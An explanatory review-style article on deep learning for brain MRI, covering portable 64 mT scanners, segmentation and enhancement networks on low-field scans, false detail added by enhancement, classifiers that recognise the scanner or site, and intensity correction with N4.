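The Hyperfine Swoop, a portable brain scanner, has a field of 64 millitesla (mT), or 0.064T, which is about 23 times weaker than 1.5T and 47 times weaker than 3T. The scanner runs from an ordinary wall socket, and its permanent magnet needs no liquid helium. According to *Remote and at-home data collection*, it weighs about 1,400 pounds (640 kg), and researchers have installed one in a cargo van. Hospitals use it at the bedside in intensive care, and researchers have used it in emergency rooms, memory clinics and countries with few MRI scanners.

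A stroke study, *Detection of Hemorrhagic Transformation of Cerebral Infarcts with Ultra-low Field MRI*, lists the Swoop's standard protocol, which takes just under 23 minutes:

| Sequence | Voxel size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | 1.7 × 1.7 × 5 mm | 7 min 50 s |
| Diffusion | 2.4 × 2.4 × 6 mm | 8 min 40 s |
| T1-weighted | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm | 4 min |
| Fast T2-weighted | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm | 2 min 10 s |

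A T1-weighted voxel therefore has a volume of 12.8 mm³, compared with 1 mm³ in a typical 3T research scan.

### What a weak magnet changes

The MRI signal weakens as field strength falls. If the signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion, a 64 mT scan has about one forty-seventh of the ratio of a 3T scan with the same voxels and timing. The Swoop's larger voxels raise its ratio by a factor of 12.8, but it is still 3.7 times lower than at 3T. Averaging repeated scans improves the ratio only by the square root of the number of repeats, so closing the remaining gap would take about 13 repeats. The images therefore have thick slices and are still noisy. Váša, Bennallick and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, point out that Hyperfine runs a neural network during reconstruction to reduce the noise and blur. Every Swoop image has therefore passed through one network before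 any analysis program receives it.

Contrast also changes, because T1 is much shorter. The stroke study's FLAIR scan has a TR of 3,000 ms and a TI of 1,290 ms. If the fluid around the brain keeps a T1 of about 4,300 ms, its signal crosses zero at roughly 1,240 ms by the FLAIR equation, so the fluid appears dark, as intended. With the T1 values that O'Reilly and Webb measured at 50 mT, grey and white matter have recovered 96% and 98% of their signal by the scan's TI. The corresponding figures for a 3T FLAIR scan with a TR of 9,000 ms and a TI of 2,500 ms are only 70% and 90%, using the relaxation times that Wansapura and colleagues measured in living brains. The T1 effect that darkens grey matter relative to white at 3T is therefore almost absent at 64 mT, and a network trained on 3T images receives images with different contrast.

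Air, bone and metal disturb a weak field less, so low-field scans are less warped near the sinuses and around implants. But Laso, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes*, found that other kinds of distortion kept them from accurately aligning Swoop scans with high-field scans of the same people. They also describe severe signal loss away from the scanner's centre. In *Detecting patterns of atrophy in cognitively impaired individuals using portable, low-field MRI*, a study of 97 people, Farnan, Sorby-Adams and colleagues (2026) had to leave out the cerebellar volumes of 22 participants because their scans did not fully cover the back of the skull.

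### High-field software on low-field scans

Cooper, Hayes and colleagues (*Bridging the gap*, 2024) scanned 70 people aged 9 to 26 on a Swoop and on a 3T Siemens scanner, then ran FreeSurfer on both sets of scans. From a single pair of T1- and T2-weighted Swoop scans, FreeSurfer measured the cortex as 46% smaller than at 3T, white matter as 34% smaller and the deep grey matter as 33% smaller. For comparison, the largest grey matter difference between 1.5T and 3T in the previous section was 9%. The correlation between the two scanners' white matter measurements was only 0.32, so the difference was not a constant offset, and the scanners ranked people differently.

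Average cortical thickness on the Swoop was within 1% of the 3T value, but the correlation between the two scanners was −0.05, so the Swoop measurements did not indicate whose cortex was thicker. The cortex is only about 2 to 4 mm thick, less than the depth of one Swoop slice.

Lesion software can fail just as badly. Laso and colleagues scanned 12 people with multiple sclerosis at both field strengths and ran LST, a program that outlines white-matter lesions on ordinary FLAIR scans. Its lesion volumes from the Swoop scans had a correlation of −0.33 with those from the high-field scans, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in a sample of 12.

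Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicMRI*, tested image reconstruction at 0.55T, about a third of 1.5T and nearly nine times the Swoop's field. They trained three kinds of network, on 1.5T scans only, to produce images of joints and spines from an eighth of the usual raw data. They then ran the networks without retraining (a zero-shot test) on 54 scans of eight patients from a 0.55T Siemens scanner. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which rises as the output gets closer to the image made from the full data.

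| Network | 1.5T test scans | 0.55T scans |
|---|---|---|
| E2E-VarNet | 38.6 dB | 29.6 dB |
| U-Net | 37.4 dB | 29.6 dB |
| Vision transformer | 36.6 dB | 30.2 dB |

A drop of 9 dB means the typical error, relative to the brightest pixel, is about 2.8 times larger. The network with the lowest score at 1.5T had the highest at 0.55T, so a ranking from high-field scans may not hold on a weaker magnet. Part of the drop probably comes from noisier reference images at 0.55T, since no network can predict random noise. The two tests also cover different numbers of body regions, ten at 1.5T and three at 0.55T. Training on all the 1.5T scans instead of a tenth of them raised the 0.55T score by 0.8 dB for E2E-VarNet and 2.3 dB for the transformer, which recovered little of the loss.

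### Training on synthetic scans

*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) trains a network on artificial scans, which a program generates afresh at every training step. The program takes a map that labels every voxel of a real brain and deforms it to make a new anatomy. It then fills in the voxels, using a random brightness and a random amount of noise for each tissue. Next it adds a random bias field, blurs the image to imitate a random slice thickness and direction, and resamples it to 1 mm voxels. The network learns to predict the deformed label map from this image. White matter can be brighter than grey matter in one image and darker in another, so the network can't use a fixed rule about brightness and has to rely on shape, position and whatever contrast the image has.

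Váša and colleagues tested a later version, SynthSeg+, on 23 healthy adults, each scanned on two identical Swoops and a 3T GE scanner. Without retraining or image enhancement, they combined three T2-weighted Swoop scans, with thick slices in three different directions, into one image with 1.5 mm voxels. The median Dice score between the 64 mT and 3T outlines, across 98 structures, was 0.74. The Dice score between the two Swoops was 0.81. Much of the disagreement with 3T would therefore appear even between two scanners of the same model. Cortical volume was 1.5% lower than at 3T, white matter was 4.4% lower, and fluid was 24.6% higher, probably because large voxels at the edge of the brain mix fluid and tissue.

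The combined image accounts for some of that accuracy. A single T2-weighted scan with 5 mm slices gave a Dice score of 0.62, and even the combined T1-weighted scans reached only 0.61. At the time, the Swoop software left the fluid partly bright on T1-weighted scans and produced dark gaps where tissues meet. Hyperfine has since changed its settings, so the same scanner model now produces a different T1-weighted image.

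*PhyMRI-SR* (2026) reports that SynthSeg did not produce complete and reliable outlines on 64 mT scans, so the researchers trained a separate low-field network instead. The paper names the original SynthSeg, while Váša and colleagues, who had more success, used SynthSeg+ with its "robust" setting, which might explain the difference.

In WMH-SynthSeg, Laso and colleagues adapted the method to white-matter lesions. Giving lesions a random brightness doesn't work well, because real lesions are darker than white matter on T1-weighted scans and brighter on T2-weighted or FLAIR scans. The generator therefore makes lesions darker when it has made white matter bright, and brighter otherwise. It also doubles the noise and the bias field, and a quarter of its images imitate the resolution of the Swoop's standard scans. Besides the labels, the network predicts a clean T1-weighted image and the bias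 field, which made it more robust in their tests.

In the 12 patients with multiple sclerosis, lesion volumes from the Swoop's FLAIR scans correlated with the high-field volumes at 0.85, and hippocampal volumes correlated at 0.86. The high-field lesion volumes came from LST, though, which had a Dice score of only 0.57 against human outlines in the same paper, so some of the mismatch may be LST's error. In 20 children and adolescents who should have had no lesions, WMH-SynthSeg marked an average of 0.95 ml on high-field scans, more than a quarter of the median lesion volume that Goodkin and colleagues found at 1.5T in patients with early symptoms.

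Farnan and colleagues ran the same program on FLAIR scans of 25 healthy volunteers, 28 people with mild cognitive impairment, 22 with Alzheimer's dementia and 22 with cognitive impairment and vascular disease. The median difference between Swoop and high-field volumes was 1.3% for white matter, 3.2% for the cortex and 10.1% for the putamen. Dice scores were above 0.72 for every structure except lesions, which scored 0.52. Total lesion volumes still correlated at 0.88, so the program found roughly the right amount of lesion but often drew it in a somewhat different place. The correlations are inflated because they pool volunteers with an average age of 29 with patients mostly in their sixties and seventies, and a wider range of brain volumes raises the correlation between two measurements.

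The team also compared the patient groups, but acquisition and case mix are again confounded. The vascular patients came from Yale and were scanned on an older hardware version of the Swoop, while the Alzheimer's patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital and were scanned on a newer one. The cortex and hippocampus were smaller in the Alzheimer's group. High-field scans showed a similar pattern, so the Swoop hardware is unlikely to have caused it.

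Monitoring patients on the new antibody drugs for Alzheimer's disease is a harder clinical test. These drugs can cause swelling in the brain (ARIA-E), so patients need repeated MRI scans. In *Evaluating Volumetric and White Matter Hyperintensity Lesion Measures for Low-field MRI*, Shimony, Keefe and colleagues (2025) used WMH-SynthSeg on Swoop scans of 23 patients on these drugs and 19 healthy controls. Four patients had swelling on their 3T scans. The program marked the right places but missed part of the affected area, and total lesion volume did not differ significantly between patients with and without swelling. Four cases are too few to rule out a useful difference, but a monitoring tool that outlines only part of the swelling could understate its severity. The program also tended to underestimate the size of the hippocampus.

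### Turning a low-field scan into a high-field one

SynthSR is an image-enhancement network trained on the same kind of random synthetic images as SynthSeg. Instead of a label map, it learns to predict the real 1 mm T1-weighted scan from which each synthetic image was generated. It turns one or more thick-slice scans into an MPRAGE-like image that ordinary software can measure.

When Cooper and colleagues processed their Swoop scans with a version of SynthSR for this scanner and ran FreeSurfer again, the correlation with 3T rose from 0.60 to 0.97 for total brain volume and from 0.32 to 0.92 for white matter. For cortical thickness it was still only 0.14.

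Islam, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes*, looked at the size of the errors in 50 healthy people. They compared raw Swoop scans with the output of SynthSR and of LoHiResGAN, a network they had trained on real pairs of Swoop and 3T scans. SynthSeg+ outlined every image. The differences from 3T were:

| Structure | Raw 64 mT | SynthSR | LoHiResGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
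| Cerebral cortex | −7.1% | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| Thalamus | −11.4% | −8.7% | −0.4% |
| Putamen | −20.4% | +1.5% | −1.3% |
| Hippocampus | −15.8% | +7.0% | −1.5% |
| Lateral ventricles | +54.0% | +55.0% | −0.2% |

SynthSR corrected the putamen, overcorrected the hippocampus and did not correct the ventricles. Ventricles grow in Alzheimer's disease, so a healthy person's Swoop scan could look like a patient's if a clinic compared it with 3T norms. LoHiResGAN did far better, but its test was easier because it was trained on the other 42 people in the same group, scanned on the same two scanners, and everyone in the group was healthy. Islam and colleagues warn that such a network could miss or underrepresent disease absent from its training data.

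Several groups now train enhancement networks on real pairs of low-field and high-field scans. The Ultra-Low-Field MRI Image Enhancement Challenge, which *Augment to Augment* (2025) describes, supplies 50 pairs of brain scans, each with one scan from a Swoop and one from a 3T Siemens scanner, in T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images. One entry, *Enhancing Ultra-low-field MRI with Segmentation-guided Adversarial Learning* (2026), estimates the tissue type of each voxel, feeds that estimate to two enhancement networks and averages their outputs. Since all the pairs come from the same two scanner models, a good result in the challenge doesn't establish that a network will work on other scanners. Children need their own data because their brains differ from those of the adults in most training sets. Baljer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-Low-Field Paediatric MRI in Low- and Middle-Income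 Countries*, trained an enhancement network for children's scans.

*Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates many plausible high-field images from one low-field scan and averages them. Its outlines of brain structures overlapped better with the 3T reference than those from SynthSR's low-field version. In 11 people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, a stricter test than healthy volunteers, the correlation with the reference volumes was 0.81 for the ventricles and 0.73 for the hippocampus. The interval around the hippocampal correlation runs from 0.25 to 0.96, too wide to tell whether the model preserves the shrinkage that doctors look for.

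### Whether the added detail is real

An enhancement network adds detail based on the brains it was trained on, so it can add a false lesion or remove a real one. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, a review, reports such errors in the second fastMRI challenge, a competition in reconstructing images from incomplete data. Many of the best-scoring networks added realistic features that were not there, and some turned abnormal structures into normal-looking ones. SSIM, a standard measure of the similarity between two images, did not reflect these errors. The public version of SynthSR deliberately replaces lesions with healthy-looking tissue so that software such as FreeSurfer can process the brain. Its output is therefore suitable for measuring volumes but not for finding lesions.

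Khole, Handa and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured*, measured how much detail a 64 mT Swoop scan captures. They aligned Swoop and 3T scans of the same person, split both into patterns from coarse to fine, and found the scale at which the two stopped agreeing. This was at features about 3.2 mm wide in eight people from one dataset and 4.8 mm wide in 11 people from another. In the first dataset, the limit across the slices was 5.5 mm. They then degraded the 3T scans, the usual way to make training pairs, and matched the noise to the real Swoop scans. The simulated scans kept detail about 1.2 mm finer than the real ones, so a network can score well on simulated scans by recovering detail that a Swoop never records.

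*Deep learning enabled fast 3D brain MRI at 0.055 tesla* reports that a reconstruction network recovered lesions in low-field data simulated from high-field scans, and gives preliminary results in patients. If the simulation kept too much detail, small lesions were easier to recover than they would be in a clinic, which weakens the evidence from simulated lesions. The developers call for a large study of patients.

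Khole and colleagues also tested whether the fine detail in scans enhanced by trained networks belonged to the patient, by checking whether it matched the patient's own 3T scan better than a stranger's. They ran this test on four people whose scans the networks had not trained on, two of whom passed every check on data quality. In one of those two, the raw Swoop scan matched the patient better than a stranger down to features 2.5 mm wide, but the diffusion model's output did so only down to 8 mm and SynthSR's only down to 6 mm, so enhancement had removed personal detail. In the other person, the raw scan and both enhanced versions all reached 3 mm. Below these limits, the enhanced images still contained sharp structure, but it matched a stranger's scan as well as the patient's.

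The test included only four people, and the diffusion models were trained on only 8 and 21, so a model trained on more data might keep more of the input. SynthSR has much broader training, but the version tested takes a single scan and is not the one built for low-field pairs. But the limit on the input doesn't depend on any of these models. The result is also compatible with the good volume measurements above, since the volume of a large structure depends mostly on its coarse shape, and Khole and colleagues exempt volume measurement from their criticism.

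Uncertainty maps offer little protection against false detail. They show where a diffusion model's repeated outputs disagree, so users might trust the areas where the outputs agree. In one of the two datasets, the outputs agreed closely on fine detail that did not match the patient.

For stroke and multiple sclerosis, the better evidence comes from scans without an added enhancement step. A 2025 review, *Low-field and portable MRI technology*, cites a study in which the Swoop identified 45 of 50 stroke patients. Stroke volumes agreed well with those from 1.5T scans (ICC 0.989 on FLAIR and 0.940 on diffusion images). The review also cites a comparison of 36 people with multiple sclerosis, in which lesion volumes at 64 mT and 3T correlated at 0.89 but differed systematically, and small lesions were harder to find.

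*Sensitivity of portable low-field magnetic resonance imaging for multiple sclerosis lesions* measured the share of 3T lesions that had a match at 64 mT and the share of 64 mT lesions that had none at 3T. The same measures would suit AI-enhanced scans. If they were taken before and after enhancement, a drop in the first would reveal erased lesions and a rise in the second would reveal invented ones. The rule for a match would need to be stricter, because a single shared voxel was enough, and an enhanced lesion could meet that standard with the wrong size and shape.

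## Brain MRI classifiers that recognise the scanner

A neural network can usually identify a scanner's manufacturer from a brain scan. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) trained three standard networks to sort T1-weighted scans into GE, Philips and Siemens. The scans came from two phases of ADNI (ADNI1 and ADNI2), the Parkinson's collection PPMI, and CALSNIC2, a Canadian study of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Average accuracy was above 98% in ADNI1, ADNI2 and CALSNIC2, and 93 to 96% in PPMI. Guessing would give about 33% in the ADNI phases, where each manufacturer supplied a similar number of scans.

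The networks recognised the scanner even though Kushol and colleagues had removed the skull, corrected the shading with N4, aligned every brain to a common template, resampled it to 1 mm voxels and rescaled its brightness. In CALSNIC2, every scanner was 3T and used 1 mm voxels, although the GE scanners used a flip angle of 16 degrees and the others 10. When the team plotted the scans by measures of image quality such as noise and shading, the scans grouped mainly by manufacturer and then by scanner model. Field strength and flip angle had smaller effects.

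The networks might have been recognising differences between the patients instead. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, avoided this problem by using scans of the same volunteers on several scanners. A classifier still identified the site with 0.79 accuracy, which fell to 0.42 after the team converted the scans to a common contrast.

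### Diagnosis on another manufacturer's scans

Kushol and colleagues also trained networks to separate patients from healthy controls, using one manufacturer's scans at a time. They tested each network on new people scanned on the same make, and then on scans from the other two makes. These are the accuracies of their best network, ADDFormer, averaged over the three training manufacturers:

| Patients compared with controls | Collection | Same manufacturer | Other manufacturers |
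|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | ADNI1 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Alzheimer's disease | ADNI2 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | ADNI1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Parkinson's disease | PPMI | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| ALS | CALSNIC2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The loss ranges from 5 to 17 percentage points, but it depends strongly on the training manufacturer. In ADNI1, the Alzheimer's network trained on GE scans scored 0.86 in both tests, while the one trained on Philips scans fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The ALS figures are the least certain because only 49 scans in that collection came from GE scanners, so the 15% that Kushol and colleagues set aside for testing came to about seven. They repeated each experiment five times with different splits, but that helps only a little with so few people.

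Avci and colleagues trained an Alzheimer's classifier on Siemens scans from ADNI and tested it on GE scans, where its balanced accuracy was 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of patients and controls classified correctly, so chance is 0.5. ADDFormer, also trained on Siemens scans, reached 0.79 and 0.83 on scans from the other manufacturers in the two ADNI phases. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that the choice of network and preprocessing matters at least as much as the change of manufacturer.

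Training on scans from all three manufacturers together gave an accuracy of 0.88 for Alzheimer's disease in ADNI1, as good as training on any single manufacturer, but the mixed training set was about three times as large. When Kushol and colleagues cut it to the size of one manufacturer's set, accuracy fell to 0.79, so mixing manufacturers lowered accuracy when the number of scans stayed the same. ComBat, a statistical correction for site differences, raised accuracy across manufacturers in only a minority of their tests.

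### How the scanner can stand in for the diagnosis

Another problem with the Parkinson's result is that the controls came from two datasets, in proportions that differed by scanner vendor. PPMI had 123 patients and 34 controls on GE scanners, 107 patients and 33 controls on Philips, and 124 patients and 107 controls on Siemens. To balance the groups, Kushol and colleagues added healthy controls from ADNI2, many for GE and Philips but few for Siemens. If they matched the number of controls to the number of patients for each vendor, about 70% of the GE and Philips controls came from ADNI2, compared with 14% of the Siemens controls.

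The controls from ADNI2 were on average more than ten years older than the Parkinson's patients, and their scans followed a different protocol, so a network could identify many controls without finding any sign of Parkinson's. Accuracy within one manufacturer was 0.88 for GE, 0.82 for Philips and 0.71 for Siemens. The share of controls taken from ADNI2 was also highest for GE and lowest for Siemens, and Kushol and colleagues suspect that this explains the low Siemens score. If so, 0.71 is probably the most realistic of the three figures.

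The same thing can happen with the scanner itself. Suppose a developer collects 100 scans from each of two scanners, and most of the patients come from scanner A:

| | Patients | Healthy controls | Answer of a network that only recognizes the scanner | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 90 | 10 | "Patient" every time | 90 |
| Scanner B | 10 | 90 | "Healthy" every time | 90 |

This network is 90% accurate and knows nothing about the disease. Setting aside a random fifth of the scans as a test set would not expose it, because the test set would have the same mix. Now two hospitals install it, each with one scanner and each with 20 patients among 100 people:

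| Hospital | Patients found | Healthy people cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only scanner A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% |
| Only scanner B | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% |

The hospital with scanner A would notice the problem within days, but the hospital with scanner B might not, because 80% accuracy sounds respectable even though the network misses every patient with the disease.

Real networks also learn some signs of the disease, but their answers can still depend entirely on the scanner. Suppose 70% of patients and 30% of controls have a shrunken hippocampus, whichever scanner they use. A shrunken hippocampus then multiplies the odds of disease by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, and a normal one multiplies them by 0.43. In the developer's data, the odds for a scan from scanner A start at 9 to 1, and a normal hippocampus lowers them only to 3.9 to 1. For scanner B they start at 1 to 9, and a shrunken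 hippocampus raises them only to about 1 to 4. The most accurate yes-or-no answer therefore depends only on the scanner, even for a network that measures the hippocampus perfectly. A brain sign would have to shift the odds more than ninefold to change that answer.

A network that correctly combines the scanner and hippocampus clues has an AUC of 0.94 on the developer's data. At a hospital with one scanner, the scanner no longer helps distinguish patients, so the AUC also falls, to the 0.70 that the hippocampus provides by itself. The network's ability to detect the disease hasn't changed, although the drop looks like a loss of accuracy on new scans.

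A developer can catch a network that recognises only the scanner by counting missed patients and false alarms separately for each scanner. Overall accuracy per scanner isn't enough, since it is 90% on both machines in the example. Testing on scans from a hospital that uses the same scanner for patients and controls also works.

Public collections still have this flaw. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) notes that in one collection of brain tumour images, almost all the images without a tumour come from a single source. Networks take such shortcuts when the data allow it. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) describes Alzheimer's classifiers trained on data in which researchers had deliberately unbalanced sex or race between the groups. The classifiers learned to use those traits, although a person can't see them in a brain scan.

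### Site signals in foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on many images, often without labels, and then reuse for different tasks. To find out what it has learned, researchers often freeze it and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its output. If the probe can predict a property of the scan, the output contains information about that property.

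Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed three copies of the same network for the hospital that had made each scan. One copy had trained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and one on CT scans. The third had random weights and no training at all. The test scans came from ABIDE-I, a collection of 546 people with and without autism from six sites. Rahbar also gave a probe the raw image, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, with no network in between. The scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect:

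| Input to the probe | Site score |
|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain scans | 0.95 |
| Network pretrained on CT scans | 0.93 |
| Untrained network | 0.96 |
| Shrunken raw image | 0.95 |

The highest score for sex, age or diagnosis, across all networks and depths, was 0.41. On a second collection with different sites, the networks scored 0.79 to 0.88 for site at the deepest stage, and the untrained network was again level with the best.

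A network with random weights can identify a hospital because random weights still turn different images into different outputs, and the probe on top learns from scans labelled by site. The signal must be very coarse, because a voxel in the shrunken image is 13.6 mm wide, several times the thickness of the cortex. What remains is mostly overall brightness, shading and the position of the head. Rahbar did not remove the skull, correct the shading or align the scans, which made the task easier than the one Kushol and colleagues set. But among the earlier work that Rahbar cites, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) found that site was still predictable after careful preprocessing, and Wachinger and colleagues could tell which of 17 studies a scan came from with 71.5% accuracy.

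Differences in age, sex and diagnosis between sites explain little of the signal. After Rahbar removed their effects from the output, the site score kept at least 95% of its value. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute.

The untrained control shows that the site signal is already in the scans and can still be detected after they pass through an untrained network. A high site score is therefore not evidence that pretraining taught the model to recognise hospitals, and cleaner pretraining data wouldn't remove the signal. But the control covers only two pretrained models of one design, so another model might add site information.

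The probe's result also does not show that a diagnostic network would use the signal. Rahbar trained the probe to identify the site, but training a network to detect a disease would favour reliance on site only if site helps to predict the disease in the training data, as in the example with scanners A and B. The signal did little harm in one of Rahbar's experiments. A decoder trained to outline brain structures on scans from two sites, using the frozen network's output, had a Dice score of 0.84 at sites outside its training data. The reference outlines came from SynthSeg, so the score measures agreement with that program.

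Removing the site signal can do more harm than leaving it in. When Rahbar deleted the directions that identified the site from the output of all five of the network's stages, the Dice score fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. The site directions evidently also encode much of the anatomy.

In one test of age prediction, too, the version of the data that revealed more about the site gave better predictions at new hospitals. The test used *OpenBHB*, a collection of brain scans from healthy people aged 6 to 88, pooled from ten public datasets. BaobabLab's competition page, *Age prediction with site-effect removal*, gives results for a network called DenseNet on two versions of the data. On minimally processed scans, a probe identified the site 15.2% of the time, among dozens of sites, and the network's average error in age at new sites was 2.9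 years. On maps of grey matter, the probe was right only 8.0% of the time, but the average error was 7.1 years.

### Why the models fail on new datasets

Recognizing the source may not cause the failures, and *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) examines another possible cause. The study passed 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets through eight frozen models, including an untrained network and a set of simple image statistics. Disease labels barely overlap between the datasets, so Luu and Tuchinov instead used a probe to identify each scan's pulse sequence (T1-weighted, T1-weighted with contrast agent, T2-weighted or FLAIR).

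Within a single dataset, the probes identified the sequence with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.97. Luu and Tuchinov then trained each probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out. For six of the eight models, including both that were trained specifically on brain MRI, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.44 and 0.55, where chance is 0.25. The other two, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, were trained on CT and MRI scans of many organs and scored 0.72 and 0.69.

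3DINO also had the highest score of the eight for revealing which dataset a scan came from, at 0.95. A copy of 3DINO with random weights had the lowest, at 0.79, but scored only 0.50 for identifying the sequence on new datasets. So a model can contain a lot of information about the source and still work relatively well on new datasets.

Luu and Tuchinov trace the failure to the way each model represents the sequence. A model turns each scan into a long list of numbers, which are the scan's coordinates in a space with many dimensions. If T2-weighted scans lie to the right of T1-weighted scans in one dataset but above them in another, a probe trained to tell them apart on the first dataset will fail on the second. Moving the whole second dataset to the centre of the space doesn't help, because its T2-weighted scans still lie above its T1-weighted scans, not to their right.

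Subtracting each dataset's average did not significantly improve sequence recognition for any model. Four methods for removing the dataset signal, tried on all eight models, brought no significant improvement in any of the 32 combinations. Every model held clear information about the sequence, so the reason Rahbar had suggested for removal failing to help, that the output held little clinical information, can't apply here. Across all the models and datasets, the probe did better on a new dataset when that dataset's directions were closer to those in the training data (a correlation of 0.60).

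The sequence is easy to recognize, and the results may not carry over to disease. In a harder test, predicting sex on new datasets, 3DINO scored 0.65, simple statistics scored 0.51, and the other models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. Part of 3DINO's advantage also came from how it rescales brightness. The 17 datasets differ in patients, diseases and preparation as well as scanners, so the experiment explains how models fail between datasets but doesn't show how much of the failure the scanners cause.

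### Scanner shift in MRI, X-ray and CT

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, compared scanner effects across types of imaging. They split each of seven public datasets in two by manufacturer, trained a network on each part and tested it on both. On the other manufacturer's scans, the AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that the drop is smallest for CT because its acquisition is much more standardized, which fits with CT numbers having a physical scale.

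The MRI figure rests on two datasets, one of the prostate and one of the breast, and neither involves the brain. Guo and colleagues compare each network's score on its own make with its score on the other make. One make's scans may simply be harder to read, so it is more informative to hold the test scans fixed and compare the two networks on them:

| Test scans | AUC, trained on the same make | AUC, trained on the other make | Difference |
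|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 | −0.134 |
| Prostate, other makes | 0.692 | 0.505 | −0.187 |
| Breast, GE | 0.836 | 0.796 | −0.040 |
| Breast, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 | −0.027 |

The average loss for MRI is 0.097, but the loss is about 0.16 for the prostate and 0.03 for the breast. The breast loss is close to the CT average and smaller than the X-ray loss, which comes from a single chest dataset. MRI's place at the top of the ranking therefore depends on the prostate scans.

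Those scans came from three Dutch hospitals, so differences between manufacturers may partly reflect differences between the hospitals and their patients. All the breast scans came from one American university, where patients probably differ less. Scores varied a lot between repeated runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.14 for the breast networks. The study is good evidence that a change of scanner usually lowers accuracy and that it affects CT little, but weak evidence that it affects MRI more than X-ray.

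### Age prediction at a 1.5T site

A larger effect appears in Mager and Hansen (2026), in *Contrastive Joint-Embedding Prediction for Representation Learning in Structural MRI*. They pretrained a network on 3T scans of 2,286 healthy people, then trained a simple model on its output to predict age from the OpenBHB scans. The test covered six further sites, of which only one had a 1.5T scanner. One version of their combined method, which averages the network's output over the brain, had these errors:

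| Site | Field strength | People | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3T | 20 | 3.87 |
| 19 | 3T | 32 | 4.25 |
| 41 | 3T | 103 | 3.16 |
| 55 | 3T | 166 | 3.52 |
| 64 | 3T | 18 | 5.43 |
| 36 | 1.5T | 56 | 12.55 |

All but one of the other versions of the method also did worst at the 1.5T site. The exception had large errors everywhere and did slightly worse at one of the 3T sites. Mager and Hansen attribute the pattern to the difference in field strength.

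A small sample can't explain the gap. The 1.5T site tested more people than three of the five 3T sites, and the uncertainty in its error is about 1.2 years, far less than the gap.

Differences between the subjects could explain at least part of it. The people at the 3T sites were between 6 and 48 years old, but Mager and Hansen don't give the ages at the 1.5T site. According to *Robust Brain Age Estimation via Regression Models and MRI-derived Features* (2023), the average age in the OpenBHB training set is 25. Age models tend to pull their estimates towards the average of their training data. A model that moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards 25 would be one year off for a 30-year-old and nine years off for a 70-year-old, on any scanner. *Mind the gap* (2022), a study of how researchers measure such errors, found that the errors vary with the difference in average age between the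 training and test groups. Its two datasets covered ages 45 to 82 and 18 to 87.

One result slightly favours the scanner as the explanation. When Mager and Hansen raised the share of labelled training scans from 5% to 100%, one version's error fell from 5.6 to 3.4 years at the largest 3T site but rose from 9.0 to 13.6 years at the 1.5T site. If the only problem were a shortage of older people in the training data, twenty times as many labelled scans should have reduced the error at the 1.5T site at least a little. A model fitted more closely to the training scanners could well get worse on an unfamiliar one.

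Mager and Hansen report only the size of the errors, but their direction would be more informative. A scanner that makes every brain look older would raise all the age estimates, whereas a pull towards the training average would make older people look too young and children too old. Because only one site used 1.5T, even a clear scanner effect could come from that scanner's manufacturer or sequence settings rather than its field strength.

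## Putting MRI intensities on a common scale

Before giving a scan to a network, most teams correct its shading and then apply intensity standardization, which many papers call normalization. Kushol and colleagues did both, and their networks still identified the scanner's manufacturer in more than 90% of scans. But the remaining scanner differences don't necessarily make diagnoses less accurate, so a fairer test of these methods is whether they make networks more accurate at new hospitals.

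### Removing the shading

The usual program for shading is N4. Tustison, Avants and colleagues (2010), in *N4ITK*, model the recorded image v at each point x as

v(x) = u(x) · f(x) + n(x)

where u is the image without shading, f is the bias field and n is noise. N4 ignores the noise and takes logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a sum. A coil that makes the outer brain 30% brighter then adds 0.26 to the logarithm of every voxel there, whichever tissue it holds.

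N4 estimates both u and f from v alone, using the histogram, which counts how many voxels have each brightness. Shading blurs the histogram because white matter, which should form one narrow peak, spreads over a range of values. N4 sharpens the histogram and estimates the most likely unshaded value for each brightness. The difference between the recorded value and this estimate at each voxel is a rough estimate of the field, but it also contains anatomy and noise. N4 therefore fits a smooth surface to the differences, subtracts it from the image and repeats the process on the corrected image. It stops when the new surface is almost flat, and the total field is the sum of all the surfaces.

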